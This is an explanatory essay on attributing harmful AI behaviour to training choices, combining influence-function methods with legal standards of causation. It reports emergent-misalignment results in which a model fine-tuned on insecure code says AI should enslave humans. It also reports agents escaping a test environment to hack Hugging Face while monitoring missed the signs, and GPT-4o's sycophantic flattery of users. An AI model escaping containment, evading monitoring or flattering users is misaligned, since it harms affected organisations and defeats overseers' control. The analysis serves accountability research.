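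Here x is the question, y is the answer, r(x, y) is the answer's reward and r̄(x) is the average reward for answers to x. π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. If every answer gets the same reward, the bracketed difference r(x, y) − r̄(x) is zero and the weights don't move. Training with no reward is therefore the same as skipping the stage, and the resulting model would also lack everything else it would have learned there. To isolate the effect of one reward, investigators have to specify the reward or rewards that the model trains on instead.

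In the invented case, suppose the company also rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems, and the 2% rate of harmful advice comes from a model trained only on those rewards. A third model is trained with a corrected approval reward. Users' approval still counts, but an answer that recommends a dangerous dose earns no reward, however much users like it. This model gives harmful advice in 5% of test conversations.

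| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Harmful advice |
|---|---|
| Maths, code and the original approval reward | 12% |
| Maths, code and the corrected approval reward | 5% |
| Maths and code only | 2% |

The approval reward accounts for 10 points (12 − 2), and its defect accounts for 7 (12 − 5). The 10 points include the 7, so the two figures should not be added. The other 3 points (5 − 2) come from rewarding approval even when the company does it properly. The 7 is the right figure for the criticism that the company designed the reward carelessly, and the 10 is the right one for the broader criticism that no company should train a chatbot on user approval at all.

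The choice can also reverse a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a regulator treats any rate above 4% as unacceptable. The company would have broken that limit even with the corrected reward, so the defect is not a but-for cause of the breach, although using the approval reward at all is.

There is usually more than one way to correct a reward. The company could have given approval half the weight, or hired raters with medical training, and these might have led to 9% and 6%. A company defending itself will prefer the correction that changes the outcome least, and its accuser will prefer the one that changes it most. A speed limit can settle this for driving, but hardly any rewards have an equivalent. In Robertson's account, the plaintiff has to specify the wrongful conduct, and the same requirement would help here. The complaint "the reward gave full marks to dangerous doses" implies a particular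 correction, while "the reward was bad" does not. The specific complaint also rules out halving the weight, which would leave that fault in place. The defect in the goblin case was similarly specific, so the natural correction was a reward unaffected by goblins.

### Settings chosen with the removed data in place

Suppose the company tried five learning rates on the mix that included the forum and kept the best one. Should the reference model use the same learning rate? Write T for the tuning procedure, so that the actual settings are T(D). There are two candidates:

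When the data changes from D to D′, the reference model can be either A(D′, O, T(D); r), which keeps the old settings, or A(D′, O, T(D′); r), which reruns the same tuning procedure on the new data.

Keeping the old training settings and retuning them can give noticeably different answers. Suppose the actual model scores 70 on a test of general knowledge. Without the forum's data, it scores 64 at the old learning rate and 67 at a newly tuned one, so the forum seems to add 6 points in the first comparison and 3 in the second. The first comparison is somewhat biased against the reference model, because the company tuned the settings only for the actual model. Old settings will therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit when the claim is that data were useful, but the error could go in either direction when the claim is that they were harmful.

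"Change nothing else" must still allow the consequences of the correction to change, although it seems at first to favour keeping the old settings. If we imagine a car travelling at 50 km/h instead of 70, we also let its stopping distance fall below 46 metres. The learning rate is likewise a consequence of the data, though an engineer sets it. For questions of responsibility, it makes more sense to hold the tuning procedure constant and let it produce new values, for the same reason that investigators should remake derived data. Settings that never depended on the forum, such as a network size that the company chose to fit its hardware, should stay as they were.

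Keeping the old values is right for the narrower question of what the forum's text taught the model when the rest of the recipe stayed the same. It also takes one training run in this example, while retuning takes five, and methods for removing a source exactly rely on fixed settings. A sensible compromise is to check on small models whether the best learning rate changes when the data change. If it doesn't, the two reference models are the same. This is probably what usually happens when the source makes up a fraction of a percent of the data.

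### Three comparisons for insecure code

Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example, show how much investigators can learn by using several reference models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not told about. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers, for example that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set fixed in advance.

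They compared this model with three others on the eight selected questions:

| Comparison model | Misaligned answers | How its training differs |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-4o | about 0% | No fine-tuning at all |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | about 0% | The code has no security flaws |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code requested for teaching | about 0% | Users ask for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class |

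The difference is about 20 points in each row, but its meaning changes with the comparison. Comparing against the original GPT-4o shows that the fine-tuning as a whole caused the misalignment. This is like plain deletion, and it leaves open the possibility that any long course of coding examples would have had the same effect. Comparing against the secure-code model rules this out, because that model went through similar training without the flaws. If it had given misaligned answers 15% of the time, only 5 of the 20 points would have been due to the insecurity of the code.

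The teaching comparison is the most informative of the three. The answers contain the same flawed code and only the requests change, yet the misalignment disappears. So the flaws and the fact that nobody had asked for them were both but-for causes. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters, which fits this result, though the experiment doesn't show directly what the model learned about intentions. They also tested a model trained to go along with harmful requests. It behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, so a general weakening of the safety training is not a good explanation.

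A company with only the first comparison might remove all insecure code from its training data, including course material that caused no such problem here. With all three comparisons, it could keep the examples in which someone asks for flawed code.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Sometimes the right correction does not change the model's training. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging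 Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Smalley (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state seeks repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

This allegation implies a comparison with the same models taking the same tests in a secure environment with somebody watching, so M doesn't change. A comparison with models that have no hacking ability, or with a company that runs no such tests, would be like telling the motorist to stay at home.

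Another of Bonta's allegations might call for a different model. He says OpenAI builds protections into its released models but deliberately omits or removes them in experiments. Correcting that would mean testing models with the protections in place, and if some protections come from training, those models would have different weights. A developer could reply that nobody can find out how dangerous a model is by testing it with its protections on. If a court accepted that, the minimal correction would be stronger containment around the unprotected model.

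It is less clear whether better containment would have prevented the attack. Bonta stresses that the models can find new vulnerabilities and break down defences quickly. According to Boone, OpenAI said that its AI had used a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Such abilities make an attack easier to foresee, but they also make it harder to show that a reasonable, imperfect test environment would have contained the AI.

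The case about monitoring looks stronger. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face. If so, competent monitoring would probably have shortened the attack even if it couldn't have prevented it. The answer again depends on whether the injury is the break-in or its full extent.

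OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Even if every lab tested its models this way, that wouldn't make the practice lawful, but it would leave the court without an established example of a safe test for comparison.

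## One retrained model or many: randomness in training and the standard of proof

Because training involves random choices, "the model without F" is still a whole range of models even after investigators have settled what to remove, what to replace it with and what to keep. Suppose they train the invented chatbot five times with the approval reward R and five times without it, changing only the seed:

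| Training | Harmful advice in each of five models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With R | 9%, 11%, 12%, 13%, 15% | 12% |
| Without R | 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% | 2% |

The two rows don't overlap, so R clearly matters. But someone who trained only one model of each kind could have found an effect as small as 6 points (9 − 3) or as large as 14 (15 − 1).

When a dataset has a smaller effect, comparing a single pair of models can even suggest the opposite effect. Suppose that models trained without some other dataset have rates of 8%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 14%, an average of 11%. The dataset raises the rate of harmful advice by one percentage point on average. Yet in 8 of the 25 possible pairs, the model trained with the dataset has the lower rate, and an investigator who saw only one of those pairs would conclude that the dataset made the chatbot safer.

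### Why the same data give different models

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on the same small photographs, varying only the random choices in training. The models got 94.4% of the test photographs right on average, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Most of that gap was luck on those particular test photographs. When Jordan split them into two halves, the quarter of models that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

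The models' answers on individual photographs varied far more than their average accuracy. About 36% of the models classified one photograph correctly, and about 61% classified another correctly. Average accuracy also varied more on unfamiliar material. For classifiers trained on a larger set of photographs, Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 points on sketches. If chatbots behave similarly, the seed will matter more for harmful advice in unusual conversations than for ordinary test scores.

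A very small difference at the start is enough to produce almost all of this variation. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same, including the seed. After long training, the altered and unaltered models disagreed on 5.14% of test photographs, compared with 5.19% for models trained with entirely different seeds.

A network's sensitivity to small changes fades quickly during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with identical randomness, but slightly altered one copy's weights at different points in training. Changing a single weight at the start reliably sent the copies towards different solutions. Small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although longer pretraining made fine-tuning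 less stable for some language models.

### Does "the same seed" still mean anything?

These results suggest that a shared seed is much more useful when the factor enters training late. If the forum scrape is in the data from the start of pretraining, removing it changes the earliest batches (the small groups of examples processed together). Jordan found that changing only the first batch had about the same effect as changing one weight. A reference model with the original seed would then differ from the actual model about as much as one with a new seed. The original seed would still make the result repeatable, provided the hardware also behaved identically.

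If the factor is introduced late in training, both models can start from the same checkpoint, and the shared seed removes much of the noise. Banaei and colleagues had this advantage because they repeated only the midtraining stage.

A matched run can still be misleading. Suppose investigators remove one harmless recipe from the first batch of pretraining, reuse the seed and get a model with a 9% rate instead of 12%. The recipe made a three-point difference in that run, but removing any other text from the batch might have had a similar effect. The result is a coincidence, as with the speeding motorist who would have missed the pedestrian by driving even faster. Repeating the comparison with other seeds would show this, because the recipe would raise the rate about as often as it lowered it.

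### One run or the whole range

Researchers have turned these concerns into two definitions of a factor's effect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define single-model attribution, which concerns how one particular training run would have gone with different data. With b for the measured behaviour and r for the random choices of the actual run,

single-model effect of F = b(A(D; r)) − b(A(D \ F; r))

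They fix the starting weights and the data order, and give each removed example a weight of zero, so it stays in its batch but has no effect on the update.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead compare all the models that training could have produced:

distributional effect of F = Δ(distribution of b(A(D; r)), distribution of b(A(D \ F; r)))

Here r varies, and Δ is whatever measure of difference the investigator chooses, such as the difference between the averages, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. The choice matters because removing data can affect the average and the spread differently. In a small example of fitting a curve to points, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions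 far more uncertain. Similarly, a dataset might leave a chatbot's average rate at 12% but widen the range from 9–15% to 2–22%. The wider range matters to a company that releases only one model, because that model's rate could fall anywhere within it.

Ilyas and Engstrom explain what is lost by ignoring the random choices. If f is the behaviour of a newly trained model and f̂ is a prediction based only on its data, then

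average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second. The best prediction for the chatbot with R is 12%, which will still typically miss by about 2 points. If the random choices are fixed, the second term is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

Their method, MAGIC, comes close to this for small removals. It calculates exactly how the finished model would respond to a tiny change in each training example's weight (the example's influence function), then extrapolates linearly to full removal. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the retrained models' errors with MAGIC's predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than guessing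 for Gemma.

The predictions got worse for removals as large as 20% of the data. The straight line would also fail badly for the invented dosing posts. Slightly reducing their weight would presumably change nothing, so the method would predict no effect from removing all 1,000.

It is reasonable to judge a claim about harm from a particular model by the single-model effect if the factor entered training late and investigators have a checkpoint from just before it did. Nobody used the other models that training might have produced. For a factor present from the start, one matched run provides too little evidence about the factor itself, so the distributional effect is better evidence.

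### How many models to train

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, studied a similar problem in tests of corrections. Researchers often train one model, apply an unlearning method to it several times and average the results. Lanyon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. For most methods, the results depended more on which trained model they started from than on randomness in the unlearning. If I is the number of trained models and J is the number of unlearning runs on each, then

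variance of the average = (1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from training and σ²_unlearn the variance that comes from unlearning. Increasing J reduces only the second part, so a thousand unlearning runs on one model can give a very precise answer about an unrepresentative model.

They advise a researcher with a fixed compute budget to do about √((σ²_unlearn/σ²_train) × (training compute/unlearning compute)) unlearning runs per trained model, rounded up, and to use the rest to train more models. Measuring accuracy on the deleted data to within a 95% interval two points wide required an average of 12 trained models for one method, 184 for another, and 1,749 for a corrected version of Selective Synaptic Dampening. This last method always gives the same result from the same starting model, so researchers had seen little reason to run it more than once.

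When every reference model requires its own training run, their formula simplifies to

number of runs = (2 × 1.96/W)² × variance between runs

where W is the width of the 95% interval. The five models with R have a variance of 5, so five runs would give an interval four points wide and 20 runs would give one two points wide. Without R the variance is only 0.5, and two runs would be enough for the narrower interval. Investigators should therefore spend more of their budget on the noisier side of the comparison. They should also train a few extra models, because the formula treats the variance as known, and five runs give only a rough estimate of it. This is out of reach for most pretraining, but Lanyon and colleagues report that fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model for their tests took about ten minutes.

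### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, define the influence of data S by how easily someone could tell from a model's behaviour whether its training included S. The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on a dataset D that contains S, and the alternative is that it was trained on D without S. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is keeping it when it is false. An investigator can make fewer errors of one type by accepting more of the other.

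They use both kinds of error because an average can hide differences. Suppose that removing one example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point one time in ten. Both raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average, but the first matters more to someone who will train once, and the second to someone who will train many times and keep the best model.

Because training consists of many small updates, Panda and colleagues argue that a single number, μ, can summarize the whole trade-off. μ is the distance between the centers of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1, someone who guesses from one model and makes the two errors equally likely will be wrong about 31% of the time. The weak dataset from the start of this section has a μ of about 0.45, so the same guesser would be wrong about it 41% of the time. For R, any cut-off between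 3% and 9% would sort all ten models correctly.

Estimating μ directly would require hundreds of retrainings, so f-INE estimates it from measurements at many points during a single run. Panda and colleagues tested this by adding 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuning data. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the biased examples in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that relies on averages. Its scores also varied less between seeds. But because f-INE substitutes variation within one run for variation between runs, a high score is a good reason to retrain without the data, not a replacement for retraining.

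### "More likely than not"

If R had no effect, the chance that the five highest of the ten rates would all belong to the models trained with it would be 1 in 252. A result that unlikely is strong evidence that R has some effect. In a civil court, however, an injured user would normally have to prove that R produced a particular harmful answer, and the hypothesis test does not give the probability of that.

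Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), describes as a probability of more than 50%. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for US judges, distinguishes between general causation, which is whether an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular person's disease. The ten retrained models are evidence of general causation.

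The probability of necessity links the two. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both in fact occurred. Let p₁ be the rate of the outcome with the exposure and p₀ the rate without it. If exposure is as good as random, so that the two groups are otherwise alike, then

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

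with zero as the lower bound if p₀ is larger than p₁. In the chatbot case, investigators can make the groups alike by giving both models the same test conversations. The lower bound is then (0.12 − 0.02)/0.12, or 83%, and the upper bound is 100%.

Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, the model with R gives 120 harmful answers and the model without it gives 20. At most 20 of the 120 would have been harmful without R, so at least 100 of them, or 83%, would not. The share could be higher, because some or all of the 20 might come in conversations where the model with R answered safely. It is exactly 100 out of 120 if R never prevents a harmful answer, but that is doubtful for language models, since retraining alone can change many individual answers.

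This conclusion holds despite the spread between seeds, because even the least favourable pair of models, 9% with R and 3% without, gives a lower bound of 67%. For the weak dataset, the averages of 12% and 11% give a lower bound of only 8%. Training thousands more models could prove beyond serious doubt that this dataset has an effect, but the lower bound would still be about 8%.

The lower bound passes 50% when the exposure more than doubles the rate, and some American courts have used doubling as a test. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required evidence of a doubled risk. R multiplies the rate by six, so it would pass this test.

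Failing the test proves much less than passing it. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that the probability of necessity can still be above 50% when the ratio is below two. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. The exposure raises the rate from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall, the rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the exposure appears protective. But the increase in the first group accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points, so at least 60% of the outcomes among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure.

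A reward could do the same if it made a chatbot safer on legal questions and more dangerous on medical ones. Investigators should therefore compare the models topic by topic. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) recounts the result that splitting the cases raises the lower bound only if the exposure increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others.

### One user's harm

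Even a figure of 83% may say little about one person. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both received dangerous advice. Investigators replay each conversation 100 times with the actual model and 100 times with models trained without R:

| Conversation | Dangerous answers with R | Dangerous answers without R | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 60 | 50 | 17% |
| Ben's | 40 | 0 | 100% |

Ben has an excellent case against the reward. Ana's question was likely to produce a dangerous answer anyway, and these figures alone wouldn't prove her claim. Medical researchers can rarely make such a comparison, because they can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Chatbot investigators can come much closer if the company has kept its logs. Replays are still imperfect, especially for long conversations, because a different early answer would have led the user to write something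 else.

The harmful answer must also have caused the injury. Suppose there is an 83% chance that the reward produced the answer Ana followed and, independently, a 55% chance that she would have been unharmed without that answer. The chance that both are true is about 46%, which is below the standard of proof even though each is more likely than not.

Some lawyers and judges object more broadly to deciding individual cases from statistics. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even ideal data on how an exposure affects groups usually leave a range of possible values for the probability that it caused the harm in one case. That is a good reason to report the whole range, but the evidence can still be useful. For example, a range of 83% to 100% lies entirely above the legal threshold.

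Another objection is that a court must be persuaded of what happened, and a number alone can't persuade it. *Causality and Association* (2007), which compares statistical and legal approaches, reports that the predominant view in the Australian judgment *Seltsam* was that courts must actually be persuaded rather than apply probabilities mechanically. But Justice Spigelman also accepted in that case that epidemiological evidence could be enough, alone or with other evidence, to prove causation for an individual. These positions are compatible, since a court could reasonably find 83% persuasive if nothing distinguished the user from the test group, but unpersuasive once it had seen Ana's replays.

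The all-or-nothing threshold is the hardest part to defend. If 120 users were harmed and the reward accounts for 100 of them, the general figure would let all 120 recover full damages. If it accounted for only 50, none would recover damages, even for the 50 injuries the company caused. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed paying everyone in proportion to the probability of causation instead. Each of the 120 users would then receive five-sixths of their loss in the first case and five-twelfths in the second, so the company would pay for about as much harm as it caused. Courts have mostly been reluctant to do this, partly because it undercompensates every real victim and pays some people whom the company did not harm. Replaying the conversations would reduce both errors, so a company that deletes its logs should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

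## Removing a training episode when later data depend on it

So far, removing a factor from the invented chatbot's training has left most of the other data unchanged. This is unrealistic once reinforcement learning begins, because the chatbot then writes much of its own training material, and every update changes what it writes next. Without an early episode, such as one conversation and its score, the chatbot might have written different answers in every later round. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this circular dependency between data and model, and warn that errors from ignoring it may compound across rounds. The same problem arises when a company fine-tunes a model on its own past answers or on users' reactions to them.

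### Replay and recollection

For a model that learns from a sequence of episodes, Rege formally defines both replay (keeping the later data as they were) and recollection (letting the altered model gather them anew). Let h be the record up to and including the episode in question, and c the record of everything afterwards. Write b(h, c) for the behaviour of the finished model, and b₀(h, c) for its behaviour if it had learned nothing from that one episode. Then

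replay effect = b(h, c) − b₀(h, c)

recollection effect = average of b(h, C) − average of b₀(h, C₀)

Here C is the data that the actual model might have gathered from that point on, and C₀ is the data that the altered model might have gathered. Rege calls recollection "conditional intervention" because it holds the past fixed and intervenes on what follows. Under both definitions, the conversation still happens and the episode stays in the record, and only its weight in learning drops from 1 to 0.

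Rege's taxonomy of attribution questions has three parts, and an investigator has to settle each one separately:

- The unit of attribution is the thing removed. It could be an item in a dataset or one particular occurrence of it. The same conversation can have different effects in the first week and the tenth, because it meets a different model.
- The treatment of the future can be replay, full recollection, or something in between, such as letting the altered model gather new data for ten rounds and then going back to the kind of data the actual model would have gathered.
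- The quantity evaluated could be the finished model's behaviour, the behaviour of a checkpoint soon after the episode, or the final reward.

### A worked example with two levers

Rege shows how far apart replay and recollection can be with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose lever 1 always pays and lever 0 pays 95% of the time. A learner pulls lever 1 with probability p, which starts at 25%. When a lever pays, the learner becomes more likely to pull it again:

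log-odds of lever 1 rise by η/p if lever 1 pays, and fall by η/(1 − p) if lever 0 pays

The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), and η is the learning rate. Dividing by the probability of the pull gives more weight to a success from an unlikely pull. If a pull earns no reward, nothing changes.

On the first pull, the learner happens to choose lever 1 and it pays. With η at about 0.275, this lesson raises p from 25% to 50%. The learner then pulls once more, with η at 1.5. To find the effect of the first lesson, we compare this learner with one that saw the first payment but learned nothing from it, so its p is still 25% at the second pull.

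| Second pull | Final p with the first lesson | Final p without it | Chance of this pull with the first lesson | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1, pays | 95.3% | 99.3% | 50% | 25% |
| Lever 0, pays | 4.7% | 4.3% | 47.5% | 71.25% |
| Lever 0, doesn't pay | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 3.75% |

With the first lesson, the average final p is 51.1%. Replay keeps the actual learner's second pulls, so it combines the results from the "without" column with the chances from the "with" column and gets 52.3%. Recollection takes both from the "without" column and gets 28.8%. The first lesson therefore lowered the final p by 1.2 points according to replay and raised it by 22.3 points according to recollection.

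Replay gives a negative effect because of the division by p. A learner that still gives lever 1 a low probability moves further when that lever is rewarded, ending at 99.3% instead of 95.3%. But replay leaves out the fact that such a learner would usually have pulled lever 0, been rewarded, and settled on that lever. The two answers differ by the effect of the changed data, which is 52.3 − 28.8 = 23.5 points. Adding this to replay's −1.2 gives 22.3. Rege proves a reversal of this kind for a slight change in the first lesson's weight, and removing the lesson entirely has the same result here.

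### When the log is enough

Replays need no new data, but Rege proves that investigators can't, in general, work out the recollection answer from them. This holds even if investigators know how likely every possible continuation was and can replay the altered model through each one.

We can translate the proof's toy environment into the chatbot case. Suppose two companies each test their chatbot privately after a certain episode and then choose either a cautious or a risky batch of training questions. The finished chatbot is harmful if the batch was risky and harmless if it was cautious, whatever it learned before. With the actual chatbot, each company would have picked the risky batch 50% of the time. If the chatbot had learned nothing from the episode, the first company would have picked it 12% of the time and the second 88%. Replay gives an effect of zero at both companies, because a given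 batch always produces the same result. Recollection gives a 38 percentage point increase in the chance of a harmful chatbot at the first company and a 38 point decrease at the second. The two companies' logs are identical and do not record how the staff would have reacted to a different chatbot.

Logged data can suffice if the model affects its future only through its recorded actions. Questions and rewards may depend on what the model did earlier, but not on anything else about the model. Investigators can then reweight each logged continuation by

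Π (altered model's probability of the action) / (actual model's probability of the action)

where Π means multiplying over all the later actions. In the lever example, the weight is 25/50 = 0.5 for a second pull of lever 1 and 75/50 = 1.5 for a pull of lever 0. Applying these weights to the actual learner's pulls gives 0.5 × 50% × 99.3% + 1.5 × 47.5% × 4.3% + 1.5 × 2.5% × 25% = 28.8%, the recollection answer, without a single new pull. Investigators also need to know the learning rule and the action probabilities, and the actual model must have had some chance of doing whatever the altered one might do.

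Training on a fixed list of maths problems with an automatic checker meets the main condition, as do conversations with users who react only to the text they see. But the result assumes enough logs to know how likely each continuation was, and a company usually has the log of only one run. For a language model, the product also covers every token of every later answer, so a few logged continuations could easily receive nearly all the weight. Although the method is exact in theory, these problems probably make it unusable for a long training run.

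Replay can also come close to recollection. In the bandit, Rege shows that the gap between them shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learner keeps some minimum chance of pulling each lever. However, the bound on this gap also grows with the number of remaining rounds, and halving the learning rate while doubling the number of rounds leaves it unchanged.

Larger systems provide some reassuring evidence. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) split an episode's influence into its effect on later updates and its effect on which data the model gathers. They predicted what would happen when they removed sets of records and retrained two simulated robots, which gathered fresh data after the removal. Including the data-gathering effect barely changed the correlation between predictions and results. It rose from 0.191 to 0.192 for one robot and stayed at 0.218 for the other. This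 is weak evidence that the data-gathering effect is small in general, because the tests covered only two consecutive rounds and, with correlations of about 0.2, both versions of the predictions missed most of what determined the results.

### Responsibility and debugging

For questions of responsibility, recollection is the better default, for the same reason that investigators should remake derived data. For example, OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the "Nerdy" personality, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Suppose that earlier models had picked up the habit from the personality reward and then wrote the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Investigators who used a replay that removed the reward but kept those examples would wrongly conclude that the reward had not caused GPT-5.5's goblin mentions, when it had caused them through the data.

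A drawback of recollection is that it requires guessing how people would have behaved. If an early episode made the chatbot sound more like a doctor, users may have asked it more medical questions, and nobody knows exactly what they would have asked otherwise. Recollection also compares two averages, although a court knows how the later episodes actually went. If the second pull was lever 1, the actual learner ended at 95.3%, far above the average of 51.1%. Comparing 95.3% with 28.8% would attribute the effect of a lucky second pull to the first lesson, so comparing the averages is fairer, but they describe the episode's general tendency more than this learner's history.

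Debugging often needs a narrower method. Hu and colleagues study a common form of reinforcement learning that alternates between collecting a batch of records and training on it. The batch is fixed within each round, so they can score each record by how it moved the model towards or away from better performance, without predicting what the model would have done next. In the most harmful records, the algorithm had typically misjudged an action badly. For example, in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, it had given credit to poor moves. Filtering out harmful records in every round made training faster and improved the final results. Replay over longer periods has the same practical advantages, since it is repeatable and identifies records that an engineer can inspect.

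But an engineer who plans to rerun the training needs recollection, because the new run will gather new data. Replay predicts that deleting the first lever lesson would raise p from 51.1% to 52.3%, but in a new run p would fall to 28.8%. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated moon landing, where some records looked harmful within their own round but helped the lander in the long run. Replay works well for finding suspicious records, but relying on it to predict the effect of deleting them is risky.

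### Skipping a whole stage

Courts and regulators will more often ask about a whole stage of training than about one episode. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model's performance and the performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage's updates and then continued. Retraining would measure this effect directly but is expensive, so they estimate it from a record of the original run.

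They start with a single update. It moves the weights, and it also changes the momentum, a running total of past updates that carries over into the next ones. They follow this displacement through each later update to see whether training would have amplified it or shrunk it, and then check how sensitive the behaviour is to what remains:

effect of update t ≈ g · M_{K−1} ⋯ M_{t+1} d_t

Here d_t is the displacement, each M is the effect of one later update on that displacement, K is the total number of updates, and g is the sensitivity of the behaviour to the final weights. The effect of a stage is the sum over its updates. Each M depends on the learning rate, the momentum setting and the curvature of the training error, meaning how quickly the error's slope changes as the weights move.

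The formula is a straight-line extrapolation, so it can fail for a stage that moved the model a long way. The exact curvature takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues substitute a simpler quantity built from the slopes. They can reduce the computation further by treating each layer of the network separately or considering only the last one. Their bound on the extrapolation error grows exponentially with the number of updates between the start of the stage and the end of training, so it is weakest for pretraining, the stage that people most often want to blame. In a moderately unstable run, the exponential factor might be about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 updates before the end and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 updates before it.

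They compared the estimates with actual retraining on four tasks, each with three stages that used different data:

| Task | Correlation for stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated differently in each stage | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

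The results for photographs of faces fit the prediction that early stages are hardest to judge, but the results for X-rays don't. These are good results for a method that avoids retraining, but a correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation between the estimates and the true effects would still be 1, and a but-for verdict can depend on the size of the effect.

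Another test is closer to how investigators would use the method. A model that detects toxic comments can wrongly learn to react to any mention of race, gender or religion. Zhang and colleagues divided one model's fine-tuning into ten stages, estimated which three had most strengthened this tendency, and retrained the model without them. The tendency weakened, as they had predicted.

All these experiments are replays, because the later stages kept their original data. Reusing the data is harmless when they come from a fixed collection. If a later stage were reinforcement learning, a replay would train the model that skipped the earlier stage on answers that the actual model wrote. Skipping a stage is also plain deletion, so it does not specify what the developer would have done instead.

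### An earlier checkpoint is a different model

Companies usually have a checkpoint from just before a suspect stage, and it is tempting to use that as the reference model. With three stages and a suspect second one, the three models to distinguish are:

- actual model: A₃(A₂(M₁))
- reference model without stage 2: A₃(M₁)
- earlier checkpoint: M₁

Suppose the company gave the invented chatbot a final round of safety training after the approval reward. The finished chatbot gives harmful advice in 12% of test conversations, compared with 2% for a model with the same safety training but no approval reward, and 9% for the checkpoint from before both stages. The approval reward therefore added 10 points, but it appears to add only 3 when the finished chatbot is compared with the checkpoint, because the checkpoint also lacks the safety training. The checkpoint is a suitable reference model only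 if the suspect stage came last and contained nothing but the suspect factor.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began returning users to the previous version the next day.

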